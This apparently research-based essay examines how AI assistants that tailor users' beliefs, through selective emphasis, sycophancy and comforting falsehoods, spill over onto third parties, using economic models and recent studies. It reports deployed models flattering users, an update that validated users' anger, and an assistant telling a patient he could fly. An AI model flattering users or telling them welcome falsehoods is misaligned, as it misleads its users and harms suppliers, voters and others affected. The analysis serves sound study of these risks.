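# How AI assistants that tailor one person's beliefs affect other people

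## Background: how one person's belief can help or harm someone else

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer one person at a time and increasingly fit their answers to that person. What the person then believes affects people who never used the assistant. The general problem is much older than AI. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. The owner doubted that the ship was safe, but his doubts made him unhappy and an overhaul would have been expensive. So he reminded himself how many storms it had weathered, trusted in Providence, and talked himself into sincerely believing it was safe. The ship sank in mid-ocean with the emigrants aboard, and he collected the insurance.

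Clifford held the man guilty of their deaths, and would have held him just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because the fault lay in how he came by the belief. One might object that the fault lay in sending the ship out, since even a shipowner who feels certain can order an inspection. Clifford replied that nobody who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, can investigate as fairly as a person in real doubt. He therefore concluded that "no one man's belief is in any case a private matter". The essay began as a talk to the Metaphysical Society in 1876. Daniel Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876* that it drew sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold and, twenty years later, a reply from William James.

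The philosopher Rima Basu argues in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018) that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, even without acting on it. *Doxastic Wronging*, by Basu and Mark Schroeder (2018), applies this idea to the hurt people feel when a loved one believes the worst of them. David Enoch and Levi Spectre disagree in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. They argue that a belief wrongs someone only through an act or attitude closely connected to it, such as refusing to hear the other person's explanation.

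### Terms, and three users

An economist could describe the shipwreck as an externality without deciding who was guilty. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, so the person deciding has no selfish reason to consider it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. A *belief externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on a third party because of what someone else believes. The belief can be true, and no one has to be at fault. For example, a buyer who learns that she has been overpaying will cost her supplier money, while a patient who stays at home after learning that his cough is infectious helps protect his neighbours.

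The shipowner himself benefited from trusting his ship. Until it sank, he had the comfort of expecting a safe voyage. Economists call this *anticipatory utility*, the pleasure or distress a person feels now from what they expect to happen later. He also avoided paying for repairs and collected the insurance money. Trusting the ship may well have been his *private optimum*, the belief that is best for its holder, leaving aside its effects on everyone else.

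Suppose an assistant had done the soothing. An assistant's *principal* is the person whose goals and instructions its makers intend it to serve, here usually its user. A *third party* is anyone else the user's beliefs affect, and a *counterpart* is a third party who deals with the user directly, such as a buyer, an opponent in a dispute or a patient. *Belief tailoring* means choosing what to tell a user, and how, based on the effect on that user's beliefs. Advocates of direct alignment and social alignment disagree about whether a tailoring assistant should consider the emigrants at all. Under direct alignment, an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, while under social alignment its goals also take those effects into account.

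The same problem arises with users more ordinary than a shipowner. A citizen asks an assistant about a tax proposal before she votes. A patient with a bad cough asks an assistant what he has, and also sees a doctor. The owner of a small firm asks whether she may withhold payment from a supplier who delivered late.

### Four kinds of belief tailoring

By personalisation, people usually mean fitting accurate content to the user. For example, the firm owner gets a correct explanation of the late-delivery clause in her contract, at a level she can follow. This kind of personalisation is in everyday use. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian and suggests suitable recipes, and notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep such memories between conversations.

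*Selective emphasis* means saying only true things but choosing the ones that favour one side. The owner hears about the two clauses that favour her and nothing about the one that favours the supplier. The nearest measurement comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, who had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked two deployed models to explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without the student's chat history, and the students rated how close each explanation came to their own politics. The history on its own made no significant difference, but where a model could correctly infer a student's views from it, the rating rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. So deployed models can lean towards a user's politics when they can infer them. The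 ratings do not show that the explanations left out anything important, since a model could come closer to a student's politics by picking a different policy to explain.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. For example, a business owner says her supplier is cheating her, and the assistant confirms it without having seen a delivery note. Sycophancy is by far the best documented of the troublesome kinds of tailoring. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found it in eleven models in public use. A sycophantic assistant can also contradict its user. When she writes that she thinks she did something wrong, it may assure her that she did not, which is what she hoped to hear.

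An assistant might tell a comforting falsehood. The owner cannot sleep, so it tells her that a court would certainly take her side, which is false, because believing it will make her feel better. As a deliberate policy this remains hypothetical, and published rules discourage it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic says plays a crucial role in training Claude, includes being truthful, non-deceptive and non-manipulative among its honesty properties, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Assistants do sometimes tell users dangerous falsehoods that they may welcome. Jain and colleagues cite a press report that ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. That is a grave failure, but nothing suggests that anyone designed the system to choose that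 belief for the man's good.

Almost no deployed assistant is known to choose which beliefs to encourage for its user's welfare, so most of the evidence on third parties has to come from studies of sycophancy and experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade. Some of that evidence still applies. If a business owner's belief leads her not to pay a supplier, the supplier loses the same money whether the assistant meant to comfort, flatter or inform her. But we can't use this evidence to infer the frequency or direction of the effects, because an assistant that looked after the owner's interests would quite often tell her she was wrong.

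### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers can make an assistant sycophantic without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts people's preferences as scores. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers while limiting how much it changes from its original version.

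Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a model endorse users' mistakes more often. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x,y) for the score. The ideal result of training is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

where β sets how hard the training pushes and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Let A be 1 when an answer endorses the user's mistake and 0 when it corrects it. The probability of endorsement then changes by exactly

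Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z(x)

with the covariance taken over the starting model's own answers. When β is small this comes to about β · p(1−p) · gap, where p is the starting probability of endorsement and the gap is the average score of endorsing answers minus that of correcting ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the starting model endorses a certain mistake 20% of the time, every endorsing answer scores half a point above every correcting one, and β is 1. Training raises the 20% to about 29%. Because of the p(1−p) term, training barely changes the rate if the model almost never endorses the mistake to begin with, but changes it a lot if the model's answers are mixed. Mixed answers seem more likely on questions about who is to blame in a quarrel than on questions of arithmetic.

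The gap comes from the people comparing the answers, who may find the agreeing answer kinder or share the user's misconception. Even if most comparisons mildly favour agreement, a few in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh them. To measure how often the gap favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, planted a wrong belief in each, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring answer from larger batches made endorsement more common, while on the others it made endorsement rarer. Approval training therefore encourages agreement with false beliefs on a large minority of questions and discourages it on the rest.

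Researchers can easily reproduce the finding that raters prefer agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic for a few minutes with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated the model as more trustworthy, competent and warm when it shared their opinion.

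One public case shows the mechanism in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI had wanted to improve the model's default personality, but admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it gave an early diagnosis that several changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

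Those clicks come from the user. The supplier, the doctor and the other voters never see the conversation and have nothing to click.

### What memory of the user changes

An assistant can use its notes about a user to leave meat out of recipes, but the same notes also record what the user would like to hear. Jain and colleagues tested whether such notes make assistants more sycophantic, using ten everyday conflicts adapted from an online forum whose members had sided against the person asking. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the asker was at fault. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's two weeks of chat raised the share of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, the newest model they tried, showed no significant change. The profile came with an instruction to personalise,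 which may have contributed to the increases. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where a stored belief could bias the answer. They built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models fail this way in normal use.

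In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write their own notes. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a claim in a first chat. The researchers then wiped everything except the agent's notes and asked neutral questions in a second chat. Across sixteen models and two agent programs, later answers failed by relying on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The agents decided what to save, so some of that difference may come from claims that were more persuasive to begin with. But when the researchers firmly told one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs without a note, which suggests that the note itself contributes to the failures. Newer models fail less often. GPT-6-Sol's failure rates were 15% and 13% in the two programs, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5,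 but a saved note still more than doubles the newer generation's failure rate.

In one of their test cases, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent records a preference for keeping everything. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent writes one that tells the client to catalogue every item. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of memory, is based on the same concern that one user's habit may not suit a task for a team or the public.

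### Three channels to third parties

The user's belief affects the client because the user acts on it, which is the most direct way a belief can affect someone else. Similarly, a citizen votes, a patient demands antibiotics that will not help him and that breed resistant bacteria, and a firm owner keeps money owed to a supplier. The stakes for any one third party vary enormously. A single vote rarely decides anything, and its effect is spread over a whole electorate, whereas one supplier bears the full loss from an unpaid invoice.

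The user may also *pass the belief on*. Clifford's examples were a villager whose few remarks in the alehouse keep a superstition alive and a mother who hands her beliefs to her children. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) give the modern examples of a citizen who repeats an assistant's framing of a policy when she argues with friends and a person whose friends copy the health advice he got from an assistant. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how far such beliefs spread. The citizen's friends probably don't hear that her opinion came from an assistant, so they have no particular reason to discount it as the product of a machine that tends to agree with her.

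Finally, *other people change their own conduct in response*. A supplier facing an unusually confident customer may hire a lawyer, or may settle for less than he is owed. The doctor may spend most of the appointment correcting what the patient read, or may give in and prescribe. Sometimes the response limits the harm, as when the doctor's correction works and the patient never takes the useless pills. Clifford thought one harm of credulity was that a man who believes whatever comforts him makes his neighbours "ready to deceive" him. Assistants could instead make people more distrustful. If suppliers come to expect every customer's assistant to take the customer's side, they will discount what all customers say, including those whose deliveries really did arrive late.

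## Models of beliefs chosen for their holder's welfare

Clifford blamed his shipowner for believing what suited him. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models what people would believe if their beliefs suited them as well as possible. The model is very close to belief tailoring, although it was written about investors and savers rather than AI assistants.

### Why a little optimism costs the optimist almost nothing

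Hopeful beliefs bring anticipatory utility, but they also affect decisions. Someone who expects to be rich next year will spend more this year, and she will be worse off if the money never comes. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that she can't have the pleasant expectation without acting on it.

They then ask which beliefs make her life go best on average. Her happiness at any moment includes memories of the past and expectations of the future, and her well-being is the average of her happiness over all the periods of her life. The simplest case has two periods. In the first, an investor puts a share w of her money into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. In the second, she spends whatever she has. Her well-being is

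W = ½ · Σ π̂ⱼ u(R + wZⱼ) + ½ · Σ πⱼ u(R + wZⱼ)

where R is the safe return, Zⱼ is how much better or worse the risky asset does in outcome j, and u turns money into utility. The first half is what she feels while she waits, so it uses the probabilities she believes, π̂ⱼ. The second half is what she gets on average, so it uses the true probabilities, πⱼ. She picks w according to what she believes.

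Suppose her beliefs start out accurate, and then a small amount of probability shifts from a bad outcome to a good one. The first half of W rises in proportion to the shift. The second half changes only because she now invests a bit more, and it falls very little because w was already at the level that maximises it. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. If the shift doubles, the gain roughly doubles and the loss roughly quadruples. For small enough shifts the gain is therefore larger than the loss, so accurate beliefs are not quite the best ones for her to hold.

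The bias stops growing when a little more optimism would do as much harm through bad investments as it adds in pleasure. Optimism is greatest where mistakes do little harm and anticipation brings a lot of pleasure. People in the model will buy a lottery ticket that loses a little money on average if the prize is large and rare enough, because having a ticket lets them dream of winning. They can't do this without a ticket, since Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people misjudge only the odds of things that could really happen.

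One can dispute whether W measures welfare. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that accurate beliefs would be best if only the last period counted. They think it is inconsistent to suppose that people plan for the future but feel nothing about it. That seems right as psychology, but it doesn't settle whether someone who cares about a person should give her pleasant feelings through false beliefs. Anyone who thinks they shouldn't would set the gain from bias at zero.

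### Why the cost to other people can be larger

W includes only one person's welfare. Brunnermeier and Parker also consider whole markets, but each person's beliefs are still the best ones for that person, given everyone else's actions. Effects on third parties have to be calculated differently, because the user did not choose her action to suit them.

If the firm owner deciding how much of a late supplier's bill to withhold is self-interested and well informed, she will withhold money up to the point where another pound is only just worth the added risk of losing a supplier she needs. Withholding ten pounds more than that makes almost no difference to her, but it leaves the supplier ten pounds short, which is a first-order loss.

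A small example, the author's own, shows how the two effects combine. Let b be the size of the user's bias towards a comfortable belief. She gains ab − (c/2)b², where a is the comfort she gets per unit of bias and c reflects how much her own mistakes harm her. A third party loses eb. With a = 2, c = 10 and e = 1.5, the user does best at b = a/c = 0.2, while the two people together do best at b = (a − e)/c = 0.05. The table also includes the case e = −1.5, where the third party gains from the bias.

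| Case | Bias | User | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias harms others (e = 1.5), private optimum | 0.20 | +0.2000 | −0.3000 | −0.1000 |
| Bias harms others (e = 1.5), joint optimum | 0.05 | +0.0875 | −0.0750 | +0.0125 |
| Bias helps others (e = −1.5), private optimum | 0.20 | +0.2000 | +0.3000 | +0.5000 |
| Bias helps others (e = −1.5), joint optimum | 0.35 | +0.0875 | +0.5250 | +0.6125 |

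In the harmful case, the belief that is best for the user leaves her and the other person worse off in total than the truth would. The truth doesn't maximize their combined welfare either. A belief with a quarter of the bias preserves more than two-fifths of her gain and does a quarter of the harm to the other person.

The private optimum makes the pair worse off overall exactly when e is more than half of a, whatever the value of c. A larger c shrinks the bias, and the gain and the harm along with it. If e is larger than a, the joint optimum is a negative bias, so the user should be somewhat gloomier than the facts warrant. Clifford's emigrants would have wanted a shipowner like that, since they stood to lose their lives while his insurance kept his own c low.

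When e is negative, other people would be better off if the user were less realistic. For example, a volunteer who overestimates how much good she does at a food bank enjoys the thought and works extra evenings. Her private optimum is 0.2 because it excludes the benefit to the people she feeds. The joint optimum, which includes that benefit, is 0.35.

The totals assume that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it. The example also follows Brunnermeier and Parker in treating any change in the user's actions as purely harmful to her. This is wrong in some dealings with a counterpart, such as when unwarranted confidence wins her a better settlement. She would then want even more bias than a/c.

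### Voting, where mistakes are nearly free

For some beliefs c is close to zero. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, argues that politics is full of them. Suppose that policy A is worth $10,000 more to a citizen than policy B, and that she comes to believe the opposite. Her mistake costs her $10,000 only if her vote decides the result. Its expected cost is p times D, where D is the $10,000 and p is the chance that everyone else's votes exactly balance. If p were one in ten million, being wrong would cost her a tenth of a cent. If twenty million people each stood to lose $10,000 from policy B, her wrong vote would cost them $20,000 between them in expectation, though still only a tenth of a cent each. (The figures for p and the population are hypothetical.)

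Caplan calls his theory *rational irrationality*. People enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they indulge themselves more when doing so harms them less, just as they buy more oranges when the price falls. The same person who checks the evidence before buying a house will believe whatever she enjoys believing about tariffs or gun control. In Caplan's illustration, the amount of indulgence grows without limit as the harm to the believer approaches zero. He supposes that the pleasure runs out first, at a "satiation point", as it does for a diner at an all-you-can-eat buffet.

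Caplan argues that voters' mistakes lean the same way, so they don't cancel out in an election as random mistakes largely would. In a 2006 debate collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he cites a US survey that asked whether "too many immigrants" was a reason the economy was not doing better. About 47% of non-economists called it a major reason, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason at all. He judges the public's answers against the economists', which is open to question. An assistant that comforts users by reinforcing their existing leanings would deepen opposite errors, which might partly offset each other at the polls, whereas the errors would add up if it nudged everyone the same way.

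The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected in the same debate that voters are ignorant rather than irrational. Most have never heard the economists' counterintuitive arguments, he argued, so they cannot be rejecting them. Caplan (2006), in *Why Not Irrationality*, quotes him as saying that "nobody needs an incentive to believe in what he thinks is true".

Caplan answers in his book that voters only have to scrutinise their beliefs less when a mistake would do them little harm, and keep their rationality on "standby" for when it would do them a lot. They don't have to discover the truth and then discard it. He describes students who get angry when he teaches that pushing up wages causes unemployment, but who ask for a sensible salary when they apply for a job. Similarly, people who are sure that poverty will get worse tend to become less sure when someone offers them a bet.

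This makes the theory coherent, but the examples don't rule out ignorance, since an uninformed person would also think harder with money at stake. In *Reply to Caplan* (2005), Donald Wittman, an economist who had defended voters' rationality, agreed that people are more likely to be irrational or uninformed when the consequences for them are small, but added that it is often hard to tell the two apart. The difference would matter a great deal to a developer, because an ignorant voter might thank an assistant for an argument she had never heard, while a voter who enjoys her mistaken belief would give the same answer a thumbs-down.

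Many voters insist that every vote matters, which also seems to conflict with the claim that they act as if their errors do them no harm. Caplan responds that historical poll taxes reduced turnout significantly, which suggests that people don't act as if their own vote were worth much. This is weak evidence, because a tax also keeps away people who value their vote but are short of money.

Voting is only the extreme case. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out in the debate that voters and consumers are the same people, and that consumers who underestimate global warming also harm everyone. Similarly, a patient who demands useless antibiotics pays for the pills and may suffer side effects, but most of the harm from antibiotic resistance falls on other people.

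### When denial spreads and when it limits itself

So far the third party has only suffered or benefited, but he may also change his own beliefs. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) examines when one person's wishful thinking makes the people around him more likely to think wishfully too.

In his model, several people share a project. Each decides whether to press on (x = 1) or stop (x = 0). Pressing on costs k, and each person later receives

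θ · [α·x + (1 − α)·x̄]

where x̄ is the share of the others who press on, α is how much a person's result depends on his own choice, and θ is what the project is worth. Before they decide, everyone sees the same piece of news. Good news means that the project is worth θ_H, and bad news means that it is worth only θ_L. A person who hears bad news can accept it and stop, or he can explain it away and press on. Denial lets him go on hoping, and the weight he puts on such hopes is s. It also makes him waste his effort.

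How people affect each other depends on the sign of θ_L. When θ_L is positive, the project still does some good after bad news, but too little to justify each person's own effort. Bénabou's example is a bank whose employees go on issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. Colleagues who ignore the bad news keep working, which improves everyone's prospects. This makes the truth easier to accept, so denial by some people makes others less likely to deny the news.

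If θ_L is negative, pressing on does damage. Colleagues who ignore the warnings keep buying toxic assets, the coming losses get bigger, and the truth becomes more frightening. Each person now has a stronger motive to look away, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Leaving out discounting, the comfort a person gets from denial is

s · r · [(θ_H − θ_L) + (1 − α)·λ·θ_L]

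where λ is the share of the others who face the facts and r is how far he trusts his own rosy version of events. When θ_L is negative, the last term is negative as well, so each additional realist makes denial less attractive. When θ_L is positive, each additional realist makes it more attractive.

People in the model are linked only by their stake in what the others do. They don't persuade one another, they have nothing to learn from one another because they have all seen the same news, and one person's effort doesn't make another's more productive. If someone's belief harms other people who share his stake and his temptation to hold it, those people become more likely to adopt it.

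If the link is strong enough, the same group can settle into either realism or denial. The condition is

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the chance of good news. The right-hand side is the damage that other people's denial does to each person. When the condition holds, there is a range of values of s for which everyone faces the facts if the others do, and denies them if the others deny them.

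In another example of the author's own, the project is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad news, and good news is 80% likely. Let α be 0.4, k be 0.2 and s be 0.55, with no discounting and no direct cost of denial. After bad news, a person whose colleagues all accept it scores 0 if he accepts it too and −0.05 if he denies it. If his colleagues all deny it, he scores −0.93 by accepting it and −0.87 by denying it. Either way he does best to think as they do, so no one in the deluded group gains by being the first to admit the truth, even though everyone in it is 0.87 worse off than in the realistic group.

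In an organisation, managers influence workers' beliefs more than workers influence theirs. A manager who makes overoptimistic investments can put workers out of a job, while workers who try harder than the prospects justify do the manager little harm. Bénabou shows that, under some conditions, whether the manager denies bad news then depends only on how much she values hope, and the workers follow her into denial or realism. They influence her only if she is already wavering. If he is right, an assistant that soothed a chief executive could change the beliefs of employees who never used it. Giving the employees candid assistants might not help much, because in the model they have already seen the bad news.

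Collective optimism can also be beneficial. When θ_L is positive, each person may stop too early because he doesn't consider how his effort benefits the others, and a team that ignores bad news avoids this problem. When θ_L is zero or negative, denial always lowers average welfare across good and bad news, partly because people who habitually deny bad news can't be sure their good news is real and so can't fully enjoy it.

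Experiments give decent support to the individual half of this theory. Bénabou reviews two in which people received objective information about how they ranked on IQ or, in one of them, also on looks. They responded less to bad news than to good, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the rank was random and so contained no information about them. The contagion is much less certain. When Bénabou wrote, no one had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or a market. He cites a finding that mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely than outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the US bubble. This suggests that the managers believed in the boom, but not that they caught the belief from one another.

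### When overconfidence helps other people

An unwarranted belief can also benefit third parties by giving them information. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) is based on this idea. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) gives a simple version, in which people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has a private hint about which choice is better, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints.

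The first person follows her hint. If the second person's hint contradicts hers, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. If the toss leads him to agree with her, the third person sees two people agreeing and copies them whatever his own hint suggests. Everyone after him does the same, in an information cascade based on one hint and a coin toss.

Suppose the second person slightly overrates his own hint, and everyone except him knows it. He then always acts on his hint, even when the evidence is balanced and he would otherwise have tossed a coin. His choice therefore reveals his hint, and later people make better decisions on average. If each hint is right 70% of the time, the third person's chance of choosing correctly rises from 74.2% to 78.4% (the author's calculation). The second person loses nothing, since with balanced evidence he has an even chance of being right either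 way. In the terms of the earlier illustration, e is negative and c is practically zero.

Stronger overconfidence does make a person less accurate. In the same example, a third person who ignored his predecessors entirely would be right 70% of the time instead of 74.2%. Bernardo and Welch call people who go their own way entrepreneurs, and in their model entrepreneurs make more mistakes and die more often. The best proportion of them for the group balances those losses against the information they provide, and depends on the size of the group, the degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of private information. According to *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017), the model was meant to explain why overconfident people exist by showing that groups containing some of them do better.

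The benefit depends on people acting on information that others don't have. An assistant that flatters each user's own hunch might produce this benefit by accident. If an assistant instead makes a thousand users confident in its own answer, someone who watches all of them learns little more than from watching one.

### What changes when an assistant does the choosing

None of these economists models one party choosing another's beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker describe an unconscious, hard-wired process, and assume that people don't notice it and can't work backwards from their beliefs to the truth. Caplan's voters relax their standards without deciding to. In Bénabou's model, people choose, consciously or not, what to pay attention to and remember. Bernardo and Welch treat overconfidence as a trait that some people have. The conclusions about assistants are therefore the author's inferences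 from these models.

An assistant would need information that a person's own mind may pick up more easily. The best bias for the user depends on the true odds and on how much her mistakes would harm her, and an assistant may not know that she is about to act on its answer. If the assistant in the illustration estimates c at 5 when c is really 10, it will choose a bias of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The user's gain then disappears, because the extra comfort only just offsets the harm from her worse decisions, and the third party's loss doubles to 0.6.

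Training on approval would push in the same direction, because users often rate an answer long before they learn how a bad decision has harmed them. The ratings are a much better measure of a than of c. An assistant that learned only from such ratings would treat every user rather like a voter, whose mistakes do her no harm.

The user may also learn that her assistant softens bad news, and she would then be less reassured when it truthfully told her that her contract was sound. The same happens in Bénabou's main model, where people know how prone they are to denial. They trust their good memories less, so doubt after good news offsets the comfort they gain after bad news. A policy of comforting falsehoods can raise the user's anticipatory utility on average only if she doesn't fully understand the policy, which makes it very hard to reconcile with honesty.

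On the other hand, an assistant could help people bind themselves in advance. Bénabou thinks individuals probably cannot decide beforehand how they will interpret bad news, but organisations can protect whistle-blowers or appoint a devil's advocate. These protections have to be in place early, because people already committed to a doomed project often refuse to listen. Before a dispute begins, a firm owner could instruct her assistant to always give her the strongest case for the other side. She would need to make the instruction hard to cancel, since she might otherwise cancel it when she most needed it.

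Finally, an assistant may advise people whose interests conflict. Brunnermeier and Parker describe a market in which everyone starts with the same money, tastes and information, and a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. If each person holds the beliefs that are best for that person, 78% of them put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Everyone is wrong about the chance and takes a risk that they could all have avoided. An assistant that chose beliefs in this way would tell some users that the asset was better than it is and others that it was worse. No single investor can see the whole pattern, but the assistant's developer could, and could also count the harm to third parties when setting the bias. In the first illustration, moving from the private optimum to the joint one makes the user 0.1125 worse off and the third party 0.225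 better off.

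## Models of what a group comes to know

A comforting falsehood leaves its holder less accurate. But an assistant can also damage what a group knows while making every member of it more accurate. The simplest demonstration uses the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with one right answer. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

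P = Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, P approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, P is about 98%, because a wrong verdict takes at least 51 mistakes on the same question.

Now suppose all 101 voters adopt the answer of one assistant that is right 70% of the time. Each voter is right ten percentage points more often than before, but the majority is now right only 70% of the time, because all the voters make the same mistakes. The assistant would have to be right about 98% of the time for the majority to be no worse off. It may well be that accurate on a simple question of fact, but it is unlikely to be on whether a tax will slow growth.

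Much of the damage comes before most people follow the assistant, as the author's calculations show:

| Voters who follow the assistant | Average voter right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 11 | 61% | 93% |
| 21 | 62% | 79% |
| 31 | 63% | 71% |
| 101 | 70% | 70% |

When the assistant is wrong and 21 voters follow it, 51 of the other 80 have to be right to outvote them, and on average only 48 are. A voter who considers only her own accuracy still has good reason to follow the assistant. The group's mistakes harm everyone who lives under the result, so this is a belief externality even though her own beliefs have become more accurate.

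### Whether personalisation restores independence

If 101 people each received advice that was right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the majority answer would be right more than 99.99% of the time. How close personalised advice comes to this accuracy depends on why the answers differ.

Chatbots often vary their answers at random, but this does very little to make a group's majority more accurate. Suppose an assistant leans toward the right answer on 70% of questions and toward the wrong one on the other 30%. If 101 people ask it each question, most of them will usually get the answer it leans toward despite the random variation, so the majority is still right on about 70% of questions.

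Answers can also differ because users know different things. A patient might report a side effect, or a shopkeeper might mention that her customers have stopped buying something. An assistant that combines such facts with general knowledge gives each user an answer with some information the others lack. This restores some independence, but only on questions where users' circumstances are relevant.

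A sycophantic assistant gives different users different answers because it repeats each user's existing view. This does no harm to the vote if those views were independent, since all 101 voters vote as they would have anyway. But political views come in blocs. Suppose each voter has a one-in-five chance of ignoring her own evidence and adopting the answer the assistant encourages. If it encourages all 101 to give the same wrong answer, the majority is right about 34% of the time. If it encourages 60 of them to give a wrong answer that suits their politics, and the other 41 to give the right answer because it suits theirs, the majority is still right about 90% of the time. As with Caplan's voters, opposite leanings partly offset each other in the vote, but this doesn't help the two camps agree.

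Which of these patterns prevails is an empirical question. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) conclude that feedback between people and AI systems is already making views more alike and may later fragment them. Independence alone also doesn't guarantee reliability. *Value of Independence Between Experts* argues that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable, and that their value comes from examining a hypothesis from different critical viewpoints.

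An assistant can remove a useful viewpoint even if people don't copy each other. Daoust (2022) imagines a jury that faces two types of question in *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*. On the ordinary type, which makes up 65% of cases, regular jurors are right 99% of the time and "erratic" jurors 10%. On the other type, regular jurors are right 50% of the time and erratic jurors 90%. Overall, a regular juror is right about 82% of the time and an erratic one 38%. Yet three regular and two erratic jurors together reach the right verdict in about 91% of cases, compared with about 82.5% for five regular jurors.

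So an assistant that taught an erratic juror to reason like everyone else would more than double her accuracy but make the jury less accurate. The numbers are chosen to produce this result, and most eccentric people are probably not experts on exactly the questions that baffle everyone else. An assistant could also avoid the problem by correcting her only on ordinary questions, if it could tell which those were.

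### Good reasoners in poor groups

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) examine the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational groups. In their model, researchers choose repeatedly among several options, such as treatments for a disease. Each researcher sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. A method for choosing counts as good if the chance of picking the best option approaches one in the long run.

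A doctor might use the treatment with the best record so far, but in round n have a 1/n chance of picking one at random. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops experimenting for good, and she eventually finds the best treatment. But she might also experiment less as evidence comes in from other people, so that with one equally active colleague her chance of picking at random is 1/n². Those chances never add up to more than about 1.6, however long her career. She and her colleague may settle on the worse treatment and never properly test the better one, although either would have found it alone.

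The opposite can happen with stubborn researchers. Suppose each researcher tries her favourite treatment with probability 1/n and otherwise uses whatever has worked best so far. Alone, she may never find the best treatment, because she tests only her favourite and the current leader. But if every treatment is somebody's favourite, someone keeps testing the best one, her neighbours see the results, and the whole network learns that it is best.

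Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that good individual reasoning does carry over to groups under a stricter condition. If each member's method would find the best option whatever the people around her did, the group will find it too. All these results describe what happens given unlimited time, so they don't show how many patients would receive the wrong treatment in the meantime.

If an assistant told every doctor to use the treatment with the best record, each doctor would get sensible advice for her next patient, but nobody would test the other treatments.

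### Why some disagreement helps, for a while

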